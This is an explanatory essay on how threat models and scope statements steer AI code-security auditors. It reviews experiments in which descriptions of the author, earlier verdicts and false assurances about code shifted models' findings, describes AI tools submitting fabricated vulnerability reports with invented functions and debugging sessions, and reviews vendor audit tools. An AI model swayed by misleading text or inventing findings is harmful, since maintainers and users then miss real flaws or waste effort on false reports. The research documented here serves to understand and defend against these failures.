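Descriptions of the author had large effects on the five open models but little average effect on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the small average effect, Claude changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions between the two descriptions of the author's security experience, 12 in the expected direction and 15 in the other. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions when told that an earlier analysis had called the code vulnerable. Only the introductions about the task and why the answer matters moved all eight models in the same direction.

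In the third row, the introduction about avoiding delays from false alarms lowered recall by about 25 points on average compared with a neutral request, while the one about preventing a breach hardly changed it. Maintainers often write exclusion lists because they are tired of false alarms, and they might naturally begin the list by saying so. This result suggests leaving that out of a scope statement and stating only what the project trusts.

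### Willingness and ability

In every row, the models flagged both vulnerable and repaired functions more often, and by nearly the same amount. Across all combinations of model and introduction, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob, because the introductions changed how willing the models were to flag code (their strictness) without making them better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

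*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six models. A firm statement that particular flaws were absent reduced both detections and false alarms, and detections fell least in Claude Opus 4.5.

These introductions probably changed how often the models flagged functions without changing how well they told vulnerable code from safe code, but the experiment was not a hard test of this. Precision stayed close to 50% throughout, which is what flagging at random would have scored, since half the functions were vulnerable. The models could barely tell the two versions apart to begin with, so a bad introduction could not have made them much worse at it.

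The introductions also had little chance of helping, because the same ones came before both the vulnerable and the repaired version of each function and so didn't indicate which was which. At best, an alarming introduction could have prompted the model to read more closely.

A change in willingness to flag code can be reasonable. If an earlier analysis is usually right, code it marked as vulnerable is more likely to be vulnerable, so a sensible judge should need less further evidence before flagging it. But here the researchers assigned the earlier verdicts regardless of whether they were true, so following them could not improve accuracy.

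They also examined the reasons the models gave, which are harder to defend. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a senior security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two and was partly right about two more. In the other five, its description of the flaw was clearly wrong, so being told about the engineer had changed its verdict without improving its analysis.

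Some of the models' poor performance may come from seeing only one function at a time. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, point out that whether a function causes a vulnerability usually depends on how the rest of the program calls it. A function that doesn't check a pointer is harmless if every caller has already done so. An auditor that can read the whole project has less need to guess, so statements that call code safe or unsafe might sway it less.

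### True and false notes about the same code

*Trusting the Tool* tested claims that a model could check for itself. Its researchers built a conventional analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, the checks that protect each one, and the checks that seem to be missing. They gave the models each function with these notes, some of which they had made false. A vulnerable function might come with a *false assurance* that the missing check was there, and a repaired function with a *false alarm* that its new check was missing. For the image converter, a false assurance would be "line 12 rejects negative tile sizes" when line 12 doesn't reject them.

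The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations. One of the first models tested, deepseek-chat, gave these results when the researchers compared true and false notes about the same operations:

| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions correctly flagged (false assurance) | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired functions correctly cleared (false alarm) | 67% | 79% |

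False assurances made the model miss more vulnerabilities, but false alarms made it more accurate. According to the researchers, a claim that a check is missing leads the model to look for the check, find it, and clear the function, while a claim that the check exists can lead the model to move on to something else. Consistent with this explanation, 80% of deepseek-chat's answers contradicted the notes when the notes contained a false alarm, compared with only 28% when they contained a false assurance.

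Another possibility is that false assurances are harder to disprove, since showing that a check is absent means reading everything that might contain it. The researchers tested this by asking deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate step. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model checks the claim at all. Difficulty may still play some part, since the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of 57 vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the 57 repaired versions.

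The pattern held up in seven models that the researchers had not used before. On average, notes that falsely called vulnerable functions safe moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and notes that falsely called repaired functions vulnerable moved verdicts six points away from "vulnerable". The exception was Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes. If an alarming note only made a model more willing to flag code, it would have moved verdicts towards "vulnerable". So a change in willingness to flag code can't be the whole explanation when a model is able to check what it has been told.

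The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm of a false assurance compared with no note. The false notes replaced true ones that described the missing check, so part of the drop may come from losing that hint. In a separate comparison, true notes about the relevant operations raised the model's detection of vulnerable functions by about six points over no notes, although that could have been chance.

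### Getting a model to check assurances

Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. A team that tries several wordings of a scope statement on one set of findings and keeps the best could likewise overestimate how well it works.

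Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. A first request compared each claim with the code, and then the claims and a list of those the code contradicted were added to the audit request. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions held back for the final test. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. Removing all assurances did not improve detection when they were false, and it lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by ten percentage points when they were true.

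A similar step could catch a scope statement's mistakes about the code, but not its mistakes about who writes the settings file.

### When misleading comments had no effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The experiment used 100 short pieces of code, each written to contain one vulnerability, and tested them without comments and with comments that misleadingly suggested the code was safe. Detection rates in eight models changed by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 vulnerabilities without the comments and 94 with them.

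One likely reason is that the flaws were easy to find. Conventional analysers could detect all of them, and the five commercial models found 89% to 96% when the code had no comments. Shahriar and colleagues found that descriptions of the author had about half as much effect on flaws with an obvious pattern as on flaws that required reasoning about how the program behaves. Many scope questions, such as whether a stranger's data can reach the faulty routine, require that kind of reasoning.

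Easy code can't be the full explanation, though. Llama 3.3 found only 72 of the 100 flaws without comments, so it had plenty of room to get worse, but it still found 71 with them. The same model was among the most affected in the experiment with introductions. Where the text appears may matter. Thornton put it in the code, where a model may treat it as part of the material to examine, while Shahriar and colleagues put it in the request. A scope statement could appear in either place, since some teams paste it into the auditor's instructions and others leave it in a file the auditor reads.

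The null result also has limits. With 100 samples, a model could have lost five detections and gained none, and the change still wouldn't have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the samples were vulnerable, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

Other evidence suggests that judgments about code may be harder to sway than judgments about other texts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after showing them a made-up score attributed to an earlier review. These made-up scores were all below the pass mark of 4, and they lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models. The average reduction was only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. But only five of the texts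 were code reviews, and the effect on them varied between models.

### What a threat model adds

In all these experiments, the right answer did not depend on the accompanying text. A function with a missing check was vulnerable whether a junior developer or a senior engineer had written it, so a model that changed a correct verdict because of the text made a mistake. A threat model can change the right verdict, as in the converter's case, so an auditor that ignores it can get the verdict wrong.

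The experiments therefore show a risk that an auditor could report fewer flaws after reading a threat model because the document sounds reassuring, rather than dropping only the flaws that the document rules out. They don't show that this happens with real threat models. In *Trusting the Tool*, giving deepseek-chat all the accurate notes raised its accuracy by only two points. This doesn't show that threat models are useless, because the notes described checks already visible in the code, whereas a threat model can supply facts that the code doesn't contain.

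To find out whether an auditor uses the content or follows the tone, one could give it different sentences about the converter in the same calm style:

| Sentence | If the auditor uses the content | If the auditor follows the tone |
|---|---|---|
| "The person running the converter writes the settings file." | It drops the settings crash and still reports flaws in reading pictures | It reports fewer flaws of both kinds |
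| "Settings files may come from anyone." | It reports both kinds | It reports fewer flaws of both kinds |
| "Experienced engineers maintain this converter." | It reports the same flaws as with no sentence | It reports fewer flaws of both kinds |

The second sentence is the most informative because it sounds as calm as the first but has the opposite meaning. An auditor that uses the content should start reporting the settings crash again. One could also reword the first sentence in an alarming style, which shouldn't change any verdict, or give the auditor another project's threat model. The auditor should explain its verdicts in all these tests, since the nine functions that GPT-5.2 flagged show that a verdict can change for a bad reason.

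A model can also give a project's own statement too little weight. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models wrote web servers that had to accept connections from other machines. A conventional analyser warned that this was risky, which is sensible advice in general but conflicted with the task. The models were told in the prompt to follow the analyser only where it didn't conflict with the task, yet they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The system deleted the flagged line and repeated the warning if the model wrote it again, so the models were under unusually strong pressure to remove the setting. Still, an auditor could make a similar mistake by reporting the converter's crash because memory corruption is usually serious, despite a statement that only the operator can cause the crash.

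A good auditor would treat the threat model as a set of assumptions and look for ways they could fail. Liu and Böhme's tool CREED does something similar with assumptions it infers from the code. In one example, a function let users cancel a payment if they belonged to the same site as the payment. CREED inferred that the developer considered site membership sufficient permission, and flagged this as unreasonable because one user could cancel another's payment. CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, and produced about 8 findings per vulnerability, compared with about 11 for the strongest alternative.

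CREED did not receive a written threat model, but an auditor could use the same approach with one. For example, an auditor told that the operator writes the settings file would look for other ways settings could enter the converter, such as through the picture format that embeds them.

### Who may write the statement

Whoever can edit a scope statement can influence the verdict of every audit that uses it. A project should therefore know where each sentence came from and review changes to the statement as carefully as changes to security-sensitive code. The auditor should use only the approved version.

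The source of a statement matters most when the auditor can't check the statement against the code. Such statements should come from people who can know whether they are true, which may mean asking those who run the software as well as those who develop it.

People acting in good faith can also write a bad statement. A team that has received the same kind of report fifty times has a reason to exclude such reports and may not think hard about exceptions. An auditor that drafts its own threat model can be wrong about whom the project trusts and then apply that error to every finding. In both cases, someone other than the author should approve the exclusions before they are used in an audit.

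## What open-source maintainers have observed

Curl publishes a list of problems that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. The AI auditors that a developer ran on curl in May 2026 read this list and demoted findings that it excludes. But people using AI tools have kept reporting bugs that curl's maintainers don't consider vulnerabilities, and rarely say which tools they used.

### A scan that followed curl's policy

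The developer Andrew Nesbitt builds security tools for open-source projects. AI security auditors open files that look like policies as they explore a project, and the ones examining curl found its vulnerability disclosure policy. They labelled one class of findings as real bugs worth fixing but outside the policy's scope. These included small memory leaks, crashes that a malicious server could cause, and problems that only someone in control of curl's command line could trigger.

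One of these findings was a stack overflow in how curl sends web forms. The user describes each part of a form with the option `-F`, and a function in curl steps through the parts by calling itself again for each one, without limit. Each call uses some of the stack, a memory area of limited size, so a form with enough parts crashes the program. An auditor proved this by writing a 150,000-line configuration file and running curl with it. It then noted that an attacker would need the user to run curl with the attacker's own configuration or options, marked the finding "excluded by policy" and filed it as a quality bug.

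As with the image converter's crash, the overflow is real, but the proof of concept doesn't settle whether it matters. The policy's wording doesn't quite settle it either, because the nearest entry concerns attackers who trick a user into running a malicious command line and doesn't mention configuration files. But curl justifies the rule on the grounds that such an attacker could just as well trick the user into running a command that deletes everything on the machine. The same reasoning covers a configuration file, which can contain any of curl's options, including ones that overwrite files. Nesbitt thinks that reasons like this let a reader, human or AI, apply the rules to cases the list doesn't cover.

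Another demotion is harder to judge. The auditor found a small memory leak in curl's code for LDAP, a protocol for looking things up in directories, and noted only that the policy excludes small leaks. But under the policy, a large leak can count as a vulnerability, and a small one might too if the leaked memory contains sensitive data. The auditor was probably right about this leak, but its note doesn't show whether it considered these exceptions.

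Nesbitt found less noise in the curl results than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This is an encouraging but informal impression. Nesbitt gives no counts, doesn't say how many of the demotions were correct, and didn't rescan curl without the policy.

Curl may also produce unusually few findings when scanned. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The Mythos scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, but the curl team confirmed only one of the five flaws it called vulnerabilities. The scan covered the code in two of curl's directories, and the policy is in a third, so the auditor may never have opened it.

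Six weeks after the first post, Nesbitt (2026) recalled that most of the auditors' output had "collapsed against" the policy and that the useful findings were buried in the rest. If so, reporting most of what the auditors found as vulnerabilities would have been a scope error. By then Nesbitt was presenting a new tool that loads a threat model before each audit, so this account isn't disinterested, but it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

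The policy also had no entry for mismatches between a program's behaviour and its documentation, which AI auditors often report. Nesbitt thinks such an entry would have removed more findings from the curl results. A mismatch is a vulnerability only if somebody relied on the documented behaviour for protection.

### What arrives in curl's inbox

Stenberg has described the reports curl receives often enough to give a rough history:

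| Period | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invented or worthless reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wave of AI reports | About one in six | Not stated | Not yet a serious problem |
| 2025 and early 2026 | One in 20 or 30 | Not stated | 30–70% |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | Much higher than before | No longer a problem |
| Average for 2026, as of November | More than 11% | About 43% | Practically gone since spring |
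| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | One of 45 completely wrong |

The fractions in the first two rows are estimates from a talk that the Linux news site LWN reported. The 30–70% range comes from slides in which Stenberg said the exact rate was hard to assess.

The invented reports could be very thorough. One in Stenberg's October slides described a function that doesn't exist, a crash that doesn't happen, and an invented debugging session that included values for the processor's registers. A threat model would not have helped with a report like that. Curl had been paying between $500 and $10,000 for each confirmed vulnerability, which gave people a reason to submit anything that looked plausible. It stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

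The reports that followed were much better, and there were many more of them. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the April rate at about double that of 2025. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Simon Willison (2026). By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The typical mistake had also changed. In 2025 senders were often wrong about the code, but by late 2026 they were more often right about the code and wrong to call the problem a vulnerability.

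That change makes a scope statement potentially much more useful. If Anthropic's scanner had demoted all 36 ordinary bugs and kept the five vulnerabilities, its precision would have risen from 11% to 56%. Among reports in general, about 15% were confirmed and 43% were ordinary bugs, so demoting every ordinary bug would have raised precision to about 26%. The remaining two-fifths or so of reports presumably include duplicates, complaints about documented behaviour and, early in the year, made-up bugs.

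These are upper limits, and curl's current policy probably couldn't reach them. Curl has been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities because, as Stenberg explains in a post from October, AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. No real application is likely to use those combinations, so he wants to reject more such reports on the grounds that the problems don't hurt any users.

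However, curl's policy still defines a low-severity vulnerability as one that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger". Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low. It could have followed that definition and still disagreed with the maintainers, whose practice no longer matched the text. Revising the definition would help, but an auditor would also need to know which combinations of options real applications use, which it can't learn from curl's code.

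Stenberg says that AI tools are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too. In a weekly message from April, he describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding it was just a bug. Some of the reports that curl rejects must have been close calls, and an auditor that reported those wasn't necessarily ignoring anything.

### What the inbox can't show

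Curl's policy hasn't stopped people from reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, but AI auditors may still be following it. The policy can stop a report only if the auditor reads it, applies it correctly and labels the finding accordingly, and the person running the auditor respects the label. Curl never receives the reports that are stopped this way.

Suppose 100 people run auditors on curl, and each auditor finds a crash that the policy excludes. Seventy auditors read the policy and demote the crash, and the other thirty report it as a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers could easily believe from those thirty reports that nobody reads the policy, although it prevented 70% of the possible reports. If only ten auditors had read it, the maintainers would have received ninety reports. Without knowing how many people ran auditors, they can't tell whether the policy prevented most of the possible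 reports or only a few.

The reports curl received improved in spring 2026, but that doesn't show that the policy works, because by then curl had stopped paying for reports and the models had become more capable.

The people who send the reports may be partly at fault. Stenberg says that both the AI tools and the people running them readily treat every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability. People get credit for finding vulnerabilities that are published, so they might well forward a finding that the auditor had labeled a quality bug.

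OSS Scanner is a partial exception to the problem of unknown tools. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, enrolled projects receive reports directly from the models without human review, so no outside reporter could have ignored a label. The scanner separates bugs from vulnerabilities, and it sent curl 23 ordinary bugs alongside the 45 findings, but Stenberg doesn't say whether it used curl's policy to separate them. He filed all 45 findings as public issues, so anyone could count how many of the 36 ordinary bugs among them the policy already excluded. A high count would mean the scanner either didn't read the policy or didn't apply it, while a low count would suggest a problem with the policy itself.

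The reports show that publishing an exclusion list is not enough to keep a project's workload manageable. Curl shut its reporting channels for a month in the summer of 2026, and since 26 October it has asked people to publicly report anything below high severity.

### Scans that maintainers run themselves

A project has more control if it runs the auditor itself. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that outside reports have lost much of their value. When he led the Go programming language's security team, he taught new members to give such reports special treatment because they brought scarce insight. Now maintainers can run the same models as outside reporters. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. If Valsorda is right, more maintainers will run their own audits and decide what the auditor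 reads beforehand.

The Apache Software Foundation reached a similar conclusion before its scan of 230 repositories in August 2026. It reports that scans using a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the auditor spent less effort rediscovering design decisions the projects had already documented. The threat models also let it limit findings to those in scope.

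This is the closest any of these projects comes to comparing scans with and without a statement, but it compares only their cost. The foundation says false positives were low but gives no rate, and it doesn't say whether it scanned the same repositories both ways. Some excluded findings evidently got through, because the foundation plans to add reviews to catch findings that the threat models already cover.

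Its staff had noticed something similar with their own earlier auditor. Giving that auditor written guidance "drastically reduced false positives", including some completely wrong inferences. The guidance described the architecture, coding standards and deployment as well as the security assumptions, so it probably prevented mistakes about the code as well as about scope.

### The Linux kernel, BIND and Log4j

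The Linux kernel's developers wrote a threat model in response to the same flood of reports. In *Documentation*, a set of changes to the kernel's guide for reporting security bugs, Willy Tarreau (2026) complained that automated tools were producing more security reports, most of which should have been ordinary bug reports. The changes added a file on which classes of problem are security bugs and set minimum requirements for AI-assisted reports. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that Linux 7.1 included the new documentation. Under the new documentation, people should also treat bugs found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same ones at once.

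The requirements for AI-assisted reports say that many such reports show no understanding of the kernel's threat model and describe invented theoretical consequences at length. In the draft, this passage did not link to the new threat model. A reviewer pointed this out, and Tarreau admitted to having missed it. Without the link, an AI auditor that reads the requirements might never find the threat model.

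A month later, in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Askar Safin (2026) pointed out a problem with the threat model's wording. The threat model says that the kernel lets local users get a "fair share" of the machine's resources, which a reader could take to mean that any unfairness in dividing processor time is a security bug to be reported privately. Safin doubted that Tarreau had meant this. An experienced kernel developer would probably never read it that way, but an AI auditor might, and would then raise false alarms.

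Tarreau planned to point reporters to the documents and "observe the effects". The kernel could be a better test than curl because its threat model was new. Comparing the share of misdirected reports before and after the threat model was published would be informative, although the AI models and the number of people using them changed over the same months.

ISC, which develops the DNS server BIND, reportedly found an 89% false-positive rate on one platform, though the only available source is Nesbitt's post from May. Without knowing what ISC counted as false, it is hard to tell whether a scope statement would have helped. Curl's OSS Scanner batch also has an 89% false-positive rate if only vulnerabilities count as valid, so the ISC figure could describe a similar batch or one made up of invented findings.

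Piotr Karwasz, who leads Apache's logging projects, including the widely used Java library Log4j, found that most borderline reports describe real behaviour that Log4j's threat model excludes. The remedy is usually one line in a function's documentation saying whether the function trusts a particular input. Because the line is beside the code, an auditor examining the function is almost certain to read it. But an incorrect line could exclude a real vulnerability. In the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, attackers took over servers by getting them to log specially written text. A note declaring logged text trustworthy would have excluded that vulnerability, one of the worst of recent years.

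*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by defnull, describes a similar report, which claimed that an attacker could tamper with a web framework's responses. The attack would work only if an application's developer put untrusted text directly into the response headers and the server software broke the HTTP standard by accepting invalid characters. Defnull sees such reports most often when somebody has asked an AI to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. A scope statement could exclude reports that depend on a careless developer, but the person asking may also need to tell the auditor that finding nothing is acceptable.

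### Whether exclusions excuse inaction

A project could use an exclusion list to dismiss flaws that its users care about. The closest objections to this concern slightly different issues. In May 2026, after a company called AI filtering of reports trivial and extremely effective, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) replied on a security mailing list that if the filter removed a report of a genuine problem, the problem would go unfixed.

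In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Michael Catanzaro (2026) criticises fellow GNOME desktop developers who refuse all AI-generated reports. Nearly all vulnerability reports now involve AI, so refusing those means refusing nearly all vulnerability reports. Catanzaro agrees that these reports often exaggerate a problem's severity and doesn't object to exclusion lists. But one of Catanzaro's reasons for accepting AI-generated reports is that attackers will find the flaws if the projects don't, and that applies equally to flaws a project has wrongly excluded.

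A user could reasonably dispute at least one entry on curl's list. The project usually doesn't consider a bug a vulnerability if a malicious server can use it only to crash curl. It argues that such a server can already cause trouble by stalling, and that applications should cope with crashes. But many devices, including cars and medical equipment, run curl's code as part of a larger program. A crash could stop that whole program, while a stalled transfer might hold up only one download. The policy allows for special circumstances, so the maker of such a device could argue that the crash should count as a vulnerability.

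The maintainers' workload adds to the worry. Stenberg says the flood of reports forced the October changes, and a list that grows under that kind of pressure could end up reflecting the team's available time rather than its users' needs. He may well be right, though, that curl's users gain nothing from advisories about absurd combinations of options.

A bug excluded by a scope or threat-model statement is still a bug, and the project can fix it in public. Curl's policy is "We fix all known bugs", and its record supports this. Of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, 41 identified real problems, and the maintainers had dealt with 30 of those within two weeks. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can say so on the public issue, and the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is good. Outsiders can also appeal to the CVE Program, which may assign an identifier when a project refuses to.

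Not every project works that fast. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the findings. Many of the reports were recent, and they covered both serious and minor vulnerabilities, so these figures don't measure how projects treat excluded bugs. But they are a reason not to assume that a project will fix a bug just because it knows about it.

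A public fix may also take longer to reach users. Security tools and software distributors watch for new CVEs, and a distributor that adds only security fixes to its older versions could skip one labelled as an ordinary bug fix. The delay hardly matters for the stack overflow in curl's form handling, but it would be serious for a flaw that the project had excluded by mistake.

The reply also depends on the auditor reporting the bug. Nesbitt's scan of curl listed the stack overflow separately, where a person could read it. Nesbitt says the newer tool uses a project's documented non-issues so that they are "never raised as bugs in the first place". This saves maintainers more time, but they can't fix a bug that the auditor never reports.

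## What makers of AI audit tools report

OpenAI has reported large falls in false alarms from an audit tool that uses a threat model. The falls may well be real, but other parts of the tool could have caused them, and OpenAI has published no test that separates the causes. GitHub and Microsoft also begin their audits with a threat model. They mainly report how many problems maintainers fixed after people had checked the reports, which is a poor guide to what the AI auditor got wrong.

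### How Codex Security uses a threat model

OpenAI's Codex Security scanner drafts a threat model from a project's code. The team can edit the draft, and later scans use the edited version to search for and rank flaws. In *Improving the threat model*, OpenAI advises teams to describe where untrusted input enters, what the program trusts, which data and actions are sensitive, and what to review first. It recommends editing the threat model before anything else if findings turn up in unexpected places or miss areas the team cares about.

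Because the code can't reveal who writes the image converter's settings file, the editing step matters most for scope errors.

OpenAI's sample threat model describes a public service for changing account details, which relies on an internal service to check identities. It lists identity checks, uploaded files and the boundaries between services as the auditor's priorities, but doesn't state whether the internal service is trusted. An auditor could easily report that a malicious identity service could take over any account, much as SPECA reported flaws that required a malicious execution client. The sample is a good guide to where to look, but a team that wants fewer scope errors would need to add a statement such as "we trust the identity service's answers".

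User feedback can also change the threat model. When OpenAI announced the product in March 2026, it said that if a user changes a finding's severity, the product can use the correction to refine the threat model for later scans. This saves the team some writing, but a correction can be ambiguous. Someone who lowers the rating of the converter's crash might mean that settings files are trusted, or that crashes do little harm because each conversion runs in a throwaway process. If the user meant the first and the product infers the second, it may start underrating crashes that a stranger's picture can cause. A team that relies on feedback should probably reread the threat model now and then.

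### What the March 2026 figures measure

The same announcement gave results from the product's private beta, which had begun the year before. In one case, noise from repeated scans of the same code fell by 84%. The rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%, and false-positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories.

OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much difference users would have noticed. The auditor in the earlier example had 20 valid findings and 80 false alarms. If "more than 50%" means the number of false alarms halved, 40 remain and precision rises from 20% to 33%. If it means the false share of all findings halved, from 80% to 40%, only about 13 false alarms remain and precision rises to 60%. Both calculations assume the auditor kept all its valid findings, but OpenAI didn't report recall. The 84% is even harder to interpret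 because it comes from a single case and "noise" could include real but unimportant bugs.

Several things could have produced the improvements:

| Possible cause | Mistakes it would mainly reduce |
|---|---|
| Users describing their product better, including in the threat model | Scope errors and overstated severity |
| The scanner trying to reproduce findings in a sandbox, an isolated test environment | Code errors |
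| Users correcting severity ratings | Overstated severity |
| Other improvements to the product, perhaps including newer models | All of these |

OpenAI's product overview, *Codex Security*, presents the threat model as a way to find likely vulnerabilities and validation as the way to reduce noise. Validation means trying to reproduce a flaw in a sandbox before showing it to the user, and an OpenAI help page gives its purpose as reducing false positives. But the converter's crash would pass such a test no matter who writes the settings file. If validation caused most of the fall in false positives, scope may have had little to do with it.

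The threat model is a more plausible cause of the fall in overstated severity, since reproducing a crash doesn't show who can cause it or how much it matters. But users' corrections also affect these ratings. A product can also overstate severity less often by rating everything lower, and OpenAI didn't report how often its product now rates flaws too low.

An *ablation*, which repeats a test with one component removed, would help separate these causes. OpenAI published none with its figures.

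The company also reported that in 30 days the product scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and raised 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. It presented the rarity of critical issues, which appeared in under 0.1% of commits, as a sign of little noise. But that percentage measures only how often the product reports a critical issue, and it would be the same if all 792 findings were wrong.

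The March figures seem to be OpenAI's latest of their kind. Yang and colleagues later measured the product's recall but not its false alarms.

### Recording what the developers intended

GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, runs its audits as *taskflows*, which split the work into small tasks for AI agents. In an interview for *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the lab, said the agents first list a program's components, its entry points and the actions users can take. For most of these, they also record what the program is meant to do.

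Stöckli's example is a library function that runs commands. This is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function. Likewise, if the image converter had an option to run a program after each conversion, an agent that had recorded the option as intended shouldn't report it, but should still report a flaw that let text hidden in a stranger's picture become part of the command.

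The researchers seldom discard the agents' results from this stage, but they sometimes add information from other sources. Adding it is probably wise, because an agent that infers intent from code could record a mistake as a deliberate decision.

The lab first focused on checks of who a user is and what they may do. Stöckli says models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, which is how flaws in these checks often show up. If nine pages of a website check that a user owns an account and a tenth doesn't, the nine are good evidence that the developers intended the tenth to check too. A missing check also tends to let someone cross a trust boundary. Scope errors may therefore be rarer for these flaws than for crashes, even without a written threat model.

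### When more instructions make an audit worse

Stöckli warns that newer models can do worse with too many instructions. Older models needed more guidance, but now it is possible to "overprompt" a model and limit its creativity. The lab tests prompts against each other and drops any added instruction that shows no benefit.

The threat-modelling stage has evidently survived this, which is modest evidence that it helps. But it might help by leading the agents to more vulnerabilities rather than by preventing false alarms.

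The warning probably applies more to instructions about method than to facts about a project. An auditor told to check every input in a fixed order may miss a better approach, but telling it who writes the settings file doesn't restrict how it searches.

The sensible rule of dropping whatever shows no benefit could still remove useful parts of a scope statement. If a team counts only the vulnerabilities an auditor finds, an exclusion will almost never appear to help. A small test could also miss the value of a rare exception. If the sentence about pictures with embedded settings matters for one finding in 100, a test on 50 findings has only about a 40% chance of including such a case. The team might then drop the sentence and later miss a real vulnerability.

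### What a 95% fix rate measures

Stöckli says that 95% of the problems the lab reports get fixed. Before sending a report, a researcher validates it by hand and includes a clear proof of concept. The researcher usually sends it from a personal account, answers the maintainers' questions, works with them on a fix and helps test it. Stöckli credits this combination for the fix rate.

The figure therefore describes the lab's whole service, including the researchers who screen the findings. If an auditor produced 400 findings, researchers discarded 380 and maintainers fixed 19 of the remaining 20, the fix rate would be 95% even though only 5% of the findings had reached a maintainer. The lab tries to deal with false positives itself, so maintainers wouldn't see how many there were.

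A fix also doesn't show that the maintainers considered the problem a vulnerability, since projects such as curl fix ordinary bugs too.

The lab's other results have a similar limitation. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) presents flaws the lab found with targeted taskflows, but a count of successes doesn't show how many false alarms came with them. The agent is open source, so outsiders could run it with and without the recorded intentions and compare the number of false alarms.

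### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a harness of more than 100 specialised agents, code-named MDASH. It first analyses a project's past commits to draw up threat models. Some agents then search for flaws, and others debate whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. The system merges duplicates and, where it can, builds an input that triggers the flaw.

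Past commits can reveal what the current code doesn't. If the converter's developers once rushed out a fix for a malformed picture, they evidently consider pictures dangerous. But if they have never fixed a flaw in how it reads settings, they may trust the settings file or may never have checked for flaws there. Microsoft lets experts fill such gaps with plugins that can describe, among other things, the trust boundaries between programs.

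In one test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private device driver and raised no false alarms. It also found 27 of 28 past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all seven in another. The last two results suggest that the threat models didn't lead MDASH to dismiss many real vulnerabilities. However, Microsoft reports no matching runs without the threat models, so the results don't show what they contributed. For the component with 28 vulnerabilities, the researchers had also written a plugin that helped MDASH prove its findings.

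In autumn 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried MDASH on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft model searched open-source code, GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that the problems were real and worked out fixes. Checking took an average of about two days per project.

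The totals don't show how many findings each stage removed, or whether any were removed for scope. Duplicates could account for a large share of the removals. In Cloudflare's audit, 39% of the findings that reached the duplicate check were duplicates. The researchers may also have discarded findings that depended on a trusted operator as part of judging whether a problem was real. But the news report doesn't describe a separate stage for comparing findings with a project's threat model.

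Scope would matter for at least some of the six. ImageMagick converts images, so its maintainers have to consider who controls the images and who controls the settings. Express and Netty are components that other developers build into network software, and whether their input is trusted can depend on the application.

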